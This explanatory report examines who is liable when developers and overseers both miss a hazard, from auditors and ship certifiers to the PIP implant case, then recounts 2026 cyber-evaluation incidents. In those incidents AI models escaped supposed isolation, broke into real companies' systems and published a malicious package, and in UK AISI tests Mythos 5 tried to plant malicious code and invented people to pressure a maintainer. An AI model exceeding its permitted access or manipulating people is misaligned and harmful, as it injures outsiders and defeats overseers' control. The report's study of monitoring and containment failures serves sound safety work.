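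The decision still depends on whether Boeing's unit members can refuse to sign. Two weeks before announcing it, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a unit member found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and a Boeing employee pressed the member to approve it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

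## Who is legally answerable for a hazard that both parties missed?

The fine that the FAA proposed against Boeing would go to the government. People harmed by a hazard that a developer and its overseer both missed have to seek compensation in court, and they usually sue the developer first. If the developer is bankrupt, or the law limits what it must pay, they may sue the overseer that was supposed to find the hazard.

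Courts have heard claims against accountants, ship surveyors and product certifiers over hazards they missed for more than a century. Judges have rarely doubted that the developer is answerable, but they have disagreed about whether the overseer is also answerable, and to whom.

### The watchdog at the cotton mill

At the end of every year from 1890 to 1893, the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill Company in England overstated the quantity and value of the company's cotton and yarn to make a failing business look healthy. An 1896 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past gives Lord Justice Lopes's account of how this misled the auditors. Apart from a stock journal, no book showed how much cotton or yarn was in the mill at any one time. Spinning also wasted 20 to 25 percent of the cotton on average, so an auditor estimating the yarn from a hundred tons of cotton would have arrived at anything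 from 75 to 80 tons, which left room for a false figure.

The court found that the auditors had not been negligent, according to The ExP Group's *What kind of dog are you?* Lopes held that an auditor must use the skill and caution of a reasonably careful member of the profession, but need not start out suspicious. Going Concern's *#TBT* reprints his description of the auditor: "He is a watchdog not a bloodhound." An auditor may believe the company's trusted employees if he takes reasonable care. The phrase became the best-known quotation in auditing, although Lopes was building on an expression already in common use, according to Chandler (1998), in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor*.

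The Supreme Court of Canada later quoted Lopes's standard in a case about a cashier who had stolen money for nearly six years. The auditors had not compared the bank's daily deposit slips with the cash book. They did not have to, because they had no reason to suspect the cashier.

Under this standard, an overseer has to investigate further once it finds a warning sign. That seems fair to an honest auditor with a limited fee, but an overseer that reads little will find few warning signs. QinetiQ never saw the open entries in the Nimrod safety case because it did not read the reports. The requirement of reasonable care therefore has to cover how much an overseer reads, so that it cannot use its failure to look as an excuse for not raising the alarm.

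### A shipowner sues its certifier

*Classification societies* are private organisations that write standards for building ships and inspect whether ships meet them. Shipowners need the societies' certificates to get insurance. Many governments also let the societies carry out official safety inspections, much as the FAA relies on Boeing's unit members, except that the societies' inspectors work for an outside body.

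In 1984 the cruise company Sundance bought a car ferry and had a Swedish shipyard convert it into a cruise ship, the *Sundancer*. Sundance hired the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) to inspect the ship for ABS's own certificate and for safety certificates that the Bahamas required. About two weeks after ABS issued the first certificates, the *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia.

The ship should have stayed afloat with any two of its thirteen watertight compartments flooded, and the rock opened only two. But water spread through two holes in an internal wall and through waste-water pipes that lacked valves, and the ship sank at a nearby pier. ABS had reported neither the holes nor the missing valves. Sundance had given ABS many plans of the ship but none that showed the pipes, and ABS had certified the ship anyway.

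Sundance Cruises sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) for $264 million and lost. In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping*, Pratt (1993) wrote for a federal appeals court in New York that Bahamian law protected ABS when it inspected in good faith on behalf of the Bahamian government. That protection did not cover ABS's own certificate, so the judges had to decide whether a shipowner could treat the certificate as a guarantee.

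They decided that it could not, mainly because the owner controlled the ship. Sundance had been responsible for the conversion, repairs and maintenance, and maritime law gives a shipowner a *nondelegable duty* to provide a seaworthy vessel. The owner can hire others to do the work but remains answerable for the result. Pratt compared Sundance to a driver who causes an accident and then sues the licensing office for saying he was fit to drive.

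The size of the fee also counted against Sundance. ABS had charged $85,000, and the claim was for more than 3,000 times that. Paying one such claim would take the entire fees from about 3,100 inspections, leaving nothing for the inspectors' wages. The judges concluded that neither side could have meant such a small fee to cover such a large risk.

For a developer, the ruling means that paying for an inspection doesn't give it the right to blame the inspector. The judges left outsiders in a different position. They cited an older New York case in which a seller of beans hired a weigher who certified the wrong weight, and the buyer recovered the loss from the weigher. Pratt wrote that Sundance was more like the seller, who was responsible for the missing beans in the first place.

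Spain later tried to use this opening, arguing that ABS owed a duty of care to coastal nations, which cannot inspect every passing ship and so depend on the societies' work. The Second Circuit, the same appeals court, acknowledged that *Sundance* had treated injured third parties as a separate case. But Spain lost in 2012 because it had not shown that ABS acted recklessly.

### The cargo aboard the *Nicholas H*

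In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a third party's claim. On February 20, 1986, a crack appeared in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, which was carrying lead and zinc concentrate from South America to Europe. The ship anchored off Puerto Rico, where more cracks developed. The US Coast Guard got the ship's owners to call in a surveyor from their classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK).

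The surveyor recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected because the ship would have had to unload and go into dry dock. On March 2 the surveyor changed his mind and let the ship sail with temporary repairs. The new welds cracked the next day. The ship sank on March 9, but no one died.

The cargo was worth over $6 million. The law limited the shipowners' liability according to the size of the ship, so they settled for about $500,000, and the cargo owners sued NKK for the rest, about $5.7 million. To settle the legal question first, the judges assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had caused the loss and that he should have foreseen the danger to the cargo. They still ruled, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

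Lord Steyn, who wrote the majority's reasons, thought it would not be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose a duty, partly because shipowners, cargo owners and their insurers had long divided the risks between them under international rules. If cargo owners could sue the societies for the rest, the societies would pass the expense on to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of the limit on their liability. NKK was also a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. Steyn feared that the threat of lawsuits would make the societies defensive and might lead them to refuse the ships that most needed inspection.

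Lord Lloyd disagreed. He thought the relationship was very close, since the surveyor knew that the ship was loaded and that whatever sank it would also destroy the cargo. He called the argument about insurance guesswork because nobody had given evidence about what it would cost the societies or whether they could pass the expense on. A practitioner's article on Mondaq agrees with him, calling the majority's reasoning "disappointing or anachronistic" at a time when the whole industry relied on the societies.

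Lloyd seems to have had the stronger argument about evidence. Steyn's prediction that the societies would turn ships away and the cargo owners' reply that a duty of care would make ships safer were both plausible. The settlement also shows how weak the incentives were. The shipowners paid about 8 percent of the cargo's value and NKK paid nothing, although these two parties had decided that the ship could sail.

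### Who should have noticed the missing gel?

Under European law, private certifiers called *notified bodies* check makers of medical devices before their products go on sale. The German company TÜV Rheinland checked Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP secretly filled implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent, so many women with the implants sued TÜV.

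One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked German courts for €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the rules required. The court answered in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if the body has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court added that certification was meant to protect patients, and left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

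This is close to what Lopes said about auditors. The outcome again depended on whether there had been a warning sign, and French judges found a large one. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, noted that TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw-material records. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019), the judges held that it should therefore have investigated further, and might have found that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the implants it sold.

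In February 2021 the Cour d'appel in Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the number of plaintiffs at more than 13,000, so the total would be about €39 million.

According to the official summary of the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the accounts open to the subcontractor's auditors showed that PIP had bought too little approved gel to make its implants, and none in 2004. The auditors had also found large and repeated departures from the approved sterilisation procedures and problems in how PIP handled complaints. The judges held that these signs justified an unannounced visit. Instead, the auditors played down their findings, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and grew steadily closer to the company. A companion ruling, the Cour de cassation's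 *Arrêt n° 299 F* (2023), refers to an appeal court's finding that the auditors should have spotted the gel shortfall at an audit in November 2004, more than five years before the fraud came to light.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that PIP hid all evidence of the other gel, that a notified body had to verify procedures and not test finished implants, and that French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a target of the fraud. All three points may be true without excusing the audits. The Kingston auditors were also victims of a fraud, but in their case the waste in spinning could hide a modest misstatement of the stock. PIP's accounts showed that it made implants in a year when it bought no approved gel, which no rate of waste could explain.

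The litigation continued after the 2023 rulings. TÜV pointed out that the judges had overturned all or part of several earlier decisions and sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon. But some of the corrections went against TÜV. The Paris appeal court had required unannounced visits only from September 2006, and the Cour de cassation objected that the warning signs had appeared earlier. It also upheld the right of patients and distributors outside the EU to claim. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, decisions in January and June 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections.

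In January 2026 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay full compensation, rather than an advance, to 371 women, most of them British. EFE, the Spanish news agency, reported that they would receive between €6,000 and €47,000 each. They had waited almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered.

In Germany, by contrast, the Bundesgerichtshof held in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) that patients could not base a claim on TÜV's contract with PIP. They could still sue on other grounds, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020). The contract therefore did not settle what TÜV owed the patients its certificate was meant to protect.

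### What counts as taking on a safety task?

American judges often consult the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that is not itself binding. Its section 324A deals with somebody who undertakes a service for one party that he should recognise as necessary to protect another. It applies whether or not he is paid. If he is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, he can be liable under any one of three conditions:

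- his carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- he had taken over a duty that his client owed to the third party;
- the harm happened because the client or the third party relied on him.

Suppose the testing firm in the invented case of the test network had promised to seal the network but left a route to the internet open. The firm would arguably meet the first condition because it built the route, and the second if the company had a duty to protect outsiders from its model. If the company skipped its own test because it trusted the firm, the third condition would apply too. A checker who relaxes because somebody else is checking, as the paired students did in the laboratory, can therefore make the other checker liable.

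A victim might still recover nothing under this section, because it covers only physical harm to people or property. A business that lost customer records and a week's sales to the model's attack would probably have to sue on another legal ground.

The section also depends on what the firm undertook to do. If the contract required the firm only to score the model's hacking skill, the firm could argue that it never took on the security of the network. Building the network might by itself defeat that argument, but the argument would be stronger for an evaluator that tested the model on the company's own machines.

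### Does liability reward overseers for promising less?

An overseer that worries about being sued has a reason to promise as little as possible, and the PIP litigation gives this worry some support. In 2018 the French judges relied on the subcontractor's own statement that it had checked the raw-material records. A certifier that never opened those records would have seen fewer warning signs, and the Court of Justice had said that certifiers had no general duty to open them, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the next certifier not to.

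A narrow promise isn't always bad for safety, though. If the testing firm writes that it will not check the connection to the internet, the company knows it has to check that itself. QinetiQ never gave the Nimrod project team such a clear statement. Describing a small job precisely may prevent more accidents than being vague about a large one, provided that somebody takes on the work left out.

Legislators can also limit how far overseers narrow their own duties. No contract can release a notified body from European law, and under the French rulings it must follow up warning signs whatever it agreed with the manufacturer. Legislators could close the remaining loophole by listing records that every certifier must examine. That would make certification more expensive, and a fraudster would learn which records to falsify.

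The case for liability rests on what an overseer gains from one more check. Suppose that another day aboard the *Sundancer* would have cost ABS $2,000 and cut the chance of a $264 million loss by one in 10,000. If ABS had to pay for the loss, the extra day would save it $26,400 on average. If the most it could lose was its $85,000 fee, the day would save it only $8.50 on average. A decent surveyor might do the work anyway, but his manager would have trouble justifying the expense.

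Liability to outsiders also counteracts a pressure common to all these cases. The party that pays the overseer usually wants a certificate soon. On the *Nicholas H*, the surveyor gave the right advice but dropped it when the owners objected. If NKK had faced a $5.7 million claim from the cargo owners, his superiors would have had a strong reason to back his first recommendation.

None of these rulings rested on data about whether inspectors become more careful after courts make them liable. Inspectors might also respond defensively, by writing longer disclaimers. Lord Steyn's worry that inspectors would avoid risky clients is hard to dismiss in a field with only a few qualified firms, such as AI evaluation. A legal limit on what an overseer must pay, like the one shipowners already have, could keep insurance affordable while still letting the overseer lose far more than its fee. The developer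 should also stay liable because it controls the system, which is the reason Pratt gave. If the overseer's liability replaced the developer's, the developer would have less reason to look for hazards itself.

### What AI laws require

Legislators have already divided the job of watching for hazards, without waiting for an AI case to reach a high court. Most of the new laws give nearly all of that job to the developer.

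Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale must evaluate the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Developers that sign it agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. They also agree to deadlines, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

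California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. A developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report.

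| Law | Does an audit reduce the developer's liability? | Must the auditor report a danger to the state? | Can anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | No. Following the code helps to show compliance with the Act but does not settle a claim for damages | No. The developer reports | Yes. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
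| California SB 53 | No. It requires no audit | No. The developer reports, though members of the public may also do so | It creates no such power. The attorney general can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | No. It requires no audit | No. The developer reports | It creates no such power. The attorney general can seek fines |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The invented case, in which a model spent a weekend breaking into strangers' computers, might meet none of these tests if nobody was hurt. The act might then not require either the developer or the testing firm to tell the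 state.

Other proposals deal with auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit could find a missing procedure or a hazard log full of unresolved entries, but it would come too late for a network left open over one weekend. California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. This would have helped customers choose an honest auditor, but it would not have specified what an auditor must do about a danger it finds.

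California's SB 813 came closest to making an audit count in court. Early versions would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or damage. That protection could persuade developers to accept outside checks that no law requires. But it resembles what the judges refused Sundance, since a developer could cite the certifier's approval against claims about its own system. If the certifier was also hard to sue, a victim of a hazard that both had missed might be unable to recover damages from either.

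### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to watch over safety, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026).

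The Accord names people who could find a hazard and people inside the company who could be told about it. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives neither the auditor nor the government's overseer legal power to halt a training run or a release, and it gives an injured outsider no claim against an auditor that missed the hazard. If the auditor warns the board and the board goes ahead, any duty to tell the state or power to stop the company would have to come from law outside the Accord.

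## How did AI models under test reach real computer systems unnoticed by developer and evaluator?

By the time Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Accord, all three and Meta had admitted that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. All four had used the same evaluator, a three-year-old startup called Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026). Irregular's *test environment*, the computers and network on which the models ran, had a live internet connection that was supposed to be off. The first known break-in happened in January 2026, but none of the companies has reported noticing the connection before late July.

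### What happened in the tests

Irregular ran *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Each attempt is a *run*, and its full record is a *transcript*. Developers turn off some of a model's usual safeguards for these tests to see what it could do without them. Network isolation is then the main protection for people outside the test.

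Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* was the first public account, published on July 30, 2026. Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs. Its prompt had told the model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. In the remaining run, it broke into a company it had found by scanning the internet. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

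On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta disclosed a break-in the next day without naming the model, which reporters identified as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Meta later said that the test took place in early July and that the model had changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Google was the last to disclose, confirming that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

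By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic disclosed in September that one of these transcripts showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems in January. After finding this incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to the original review. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents, which now included seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious.

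| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic will report in July | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Constantin |
| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into a website | EconoTimes |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in an unrelated test | Anthropic |
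| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests and halts all cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the victims | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic goes public | Anthropic |
| August 4 and 5 | OpenAI and then Meta go public | OpenAI; SiliconANGLE |
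| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident | Anthropic |
| About September 18 | Google confirms its incidents | Constantin |

### How rare were the break-ins?

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought Claude could have got online. The six it found to have reached real systems amount to about one in 23,500. Nobody has published how many of the runs really had an open connection, and the rate among those may have been much higher.

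Irregular wrote in its August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that testing before a release usually takes at least thousands of simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a client that ordered 5,000 simulations would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one break-in (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

### Months unread, then found in a day

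Anthropic began its review on a Thursday because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It found suspicious transcripts that day and had identified all three incidents by Friday. The oldest incident had been in its records since April.

Anthropic had therefore done part of the first of the five monitoring tasks, collecting evidence, but nobody had recognised the hazard in that evidence. Once somebody did, the company took only hours to decide to stop the tests. Similarly, NASA's quality office at Marshall had reports of damaged O-rings, but nobody had connected them.

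Some of the transcripts would have been easy to understand. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. In the January run, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Each run in the four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching would have had time to step in.

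Outsiders also had part of the evidence. PyPI, the public registry where Claude published its malicious package, automatically removed the package after about an hour, but nobody traced it back to the test as a result. Anthropic told PyPI's staff about the incident after its own review.

### Who should have checked the connection?

Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and that measures on both sides could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. One such measure was to test every route to the internet before the runs began. Irregular had built the environment, so it could have done this easily. But Anthropic had written the prompt that told Claude there was no internet access, so it had good reason to check.

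The companies could also have read the logs during the tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular argued that real-time monitoring is hard because a hacking test fills the logs with attacks. Ordinary security tools flag most of the permitted attacks, and the break-ins usually came hundreds of steps into a run.

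This explains why software has trouble telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but not why nobody noticed the connection. On a network that should be sealed, any traffic to an outside address is a fault, whatever its purpose, and a simple filter can block it. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, in which case the filter would need a list of permitted addresses, but Anthropic's tests were not supposed to have any internet access.

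Small samples of transcripts would probably have missed the break-ins. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were. If it had picked 1 percent of the 141,006 runs at random, or about 1,400 transcripts, it would have had a 6 percent chance of including any of the six runs with break-ins (1 − 0.99⁶). A 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance. A reviewer looking for any contact with an outside address would have had a better chance of finding a problem, since the connection was presumably open in many runs that did no damage. Random reading would also have worked much better on the Nimrod safety case, where 40 percent of the hazards were open.

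The other three developers have said less about their own monitoring. In a letter dated two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta had adequate real-time detection and proper rules for deciding who may lower a model's safeguards. All four developers had a chance to catch the problem and missed it, probably because each relied on Irregular's setup.

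### Warning the other clients

Anthropic identified the incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified Irregular on Monday, July 27. It had already stopped its own tests, but its competitors used the same environment, and only Irregular could protect them. The companies have not said whether Irregular ran tests for anyone else that weekend. Anthropic had good reason to confirm its findings before accusing a supplier, but it could have called Irregular before then and asked it to check its internet connection.

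Constantin reports that Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and has confirmed that it told the relevant developers in late July. A shared evaluator can pass one client's discovery to the others within days, but a single mistake by the evaluator can also affect all of its clients.

The public waited much longer to be told. On August 7, Irregular would not say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If it had informed Google in late July, it already knew that at least one other client had. In its August post, Irregular wrote in one place that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, and in another that it had waited for "some of the relevant parties". Google did not confirm its incidents until a month after that post.

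An evaluator has reasons to let its clients disclose an incident first, because they pay it and their models are confidential. But the companies whose systems the models broke into were not clients, and they needed a warning whether or not a developer was ready to go public. Irregular was not legally required to tell them anything, according to The Next Web. The developers' own reporting duties don't fully close this gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that these duties begin only when a company knows of an incident. A developer that doesn't read its transcripts may therefore never have anything to report.

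### Anthropic's account and Irregular's

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner. It said many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Of the three meanings of "responsible", Anthropic was accepting the task of preventing another incident, but not legal liability for the earlier ones. This was a useful position because a company that waits to settle its supplier's share of the blame may leave the same fault unfixed in the meantime.

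Anthropic has not explained what the two companies misunderstood. Each may have expected the other to seal the network, as in the invented case, or both may have relied on the same wrong description. Irregular's plan to document and agree each test's setup with its customers suggests they had not been clear enough with each other. No account shows that either company checked less carefully because the other was also checking. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's admission that a company-wide security effort it started in April tightened many of its own systems but missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

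Irregular's account focuses on the fictional company. Irregular's engineers had checked that no real business had the company's name, but they missed a little-known website with a matching address. The instructions gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target. In most runs the models stayed there, but in a handful they went to the real site.

The coincidence in names explains why the models chose that website, but they could reach it only because the network wasn't sealed. Through the open connection, Claude found other victims that had no such link to the exercise.

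Irregular also wrote that the companies' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario" and were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic, however, had written that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant that the scenarios shared one faulty setting. That would support its claim of a single cause, but several organisations still suffered separate break-ins.

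### What the critics said

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also objected that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the website being little known, and the fact that new websites can appear after engineers design a test. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking its fictional names would solve only the last of these problems.

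Woodward's most serious complaint was that the post contained no dates, no names of those responsible for the fixes and no way for an outsider to verify them. Checking that the fix worked is part of the fifth monitoring task, but the public has only Irregular's word that no problems remain. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said the difficulty of reading the logs "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

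Irregular says in its post that it made sure the affected outsiders were told, though it gives no number or date. One criticism in The Record, that Irregular had not said whether they had been told, therefore looks too harsh.

Other experts disagreed about how avoidable the mistake was. The Next Web quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who called isolation from the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, thought a firm could follow every existing best practice and still need new ones. Fredrikson's point applies better to the attack on Hugging Face, where the models used an unknown software flaw to escape, than to Irregular's tests, where they used a connection that was already open.

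Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a conference in London on November 3 that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed the problem that day, according to EconoTimes, which cited Bloomberg. He also mentioned time pressure. Irregular says a typical evaluation takes 48 to 72 hours.

Lahav's statement makes the error sound like a skipped step, which is easier to fix than a disagreement about who does what. But it is unclear what he meant by "that day". The known incidents run from January to July, so it can hardly be the day the problem began. If he meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, the company acted promptly, but only after its own checks had missed it for about six months.

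### What remains undisclosed

Nobody has published a total number of incidents or victims. The four companies' figures for outside organisations add up to eight, excluding the January case. The true total could be lower, because Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same website, or higher, if other clients or undiscovered runs are involved. None of the companies has named the organisations or explained what its contract with Irregular said about isolating the network.

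Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about whether the police had contacted them or whether any victim was considering legal action. Meta promised a "full retrospective", according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, and has since released some findings. Irregular promised a paper on best practices, but as of November 3 it had no publication date.

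METR's investigation could answer some of these questions. Anthropic said in September that it had agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and let employees share confidential information. The first agreement was for eight weeks, and the two could extend it. If it began when Anthropic announced it, it would have run out on about November 4. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but it covered the company's use of AI in its own research and was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. No findings on the incidents had become public by then.

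Anthropic found the January incident before the investigation began, while preparing files for METR. A developer that expects an outsider to go through its records may search them more thoroughly itself, much as people in laboratory experiments checked more when they expected feedback on their own work.

### When the evaluator owned the whole test

In the same week that Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, models also misbehaved in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

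AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

These runs began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI on August 3 and published its report the next day.

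AISI caught the problem in about three days, while Irregular and its clients took months. AISI had built the environment, run the models and watched the traffic itself, so its security staff knew whom to call and the evaluation team could stop everything on its own. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Irregular, because AISI had far fewer runs to watch and Tor traffic is conspicuous. A quieter attack might have gone unnoticed for longer. But AISI's alert came from general network monitoring, and similar monitoring could have exposed Irregular's open connection without anyone interpreting a hacking log.

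Having a single owner did not prevent the incident. AISI had started allowing internet access when models were weaker, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as they improved. It had not told the models what they were allowed to do on the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look as if they could complete the task only by breaking the rules. It also had no monitoring designed to stop a run in progress. An outside reviewer might have questioned the internet access, although outside evaluators had commonly allowed it too.

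AISI's figures also suggest that the rate in Irregular's tests depended heavily on how many runs were online. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions. That is 21 percent of its 43 runs, compared with Anthropic's six incidents in 141,006 runs. The tasks and models differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a developer should not assume that its models will misuse an open connection only once in 20,000 runs.

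On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a review of the July tests. AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Its experiments support this. The Indian Express reports in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that Mythos 5 attacked just as often after researchers edited a summary of its earlier actions to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

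Clearer instructions may still help with some models. When Anthropic replayed the Irregular runs with clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often. But an evaluator runs the test to find out how a new model will respond, so it usually can't know in advance.

Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's tests immediately, but those systems were not monitoring the tests. AISI was running the model with its safeguards off, and its own monitoring was weaker than Anthropic's.

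### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them by August 31 under new rules, which it also applies to its own tests. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and the rules add several more. Tests have no internet access by default. Before the real runs, the evaluator has the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the challenge has a solution, since models often look elsewhere when a target is offline. The prompt must use the wording "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false. An automatic monitor watches each run, stops it if the model leaves the permitted area and alerts a person.

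The rules also require someone to verify the network's configuration before every evaluation. This is presumably the evaluator's job, since Anthropic asks its partners to commit to the rules, but the published version doesn't specify whether Anthropic will repeat the check. If Anthropic doesn't, the isolation will again depend on one company's assurance.

Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to The Next Web. It has also promised more manual review, better log monitoring and a team to challenge its assumptions. AISI began building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions.

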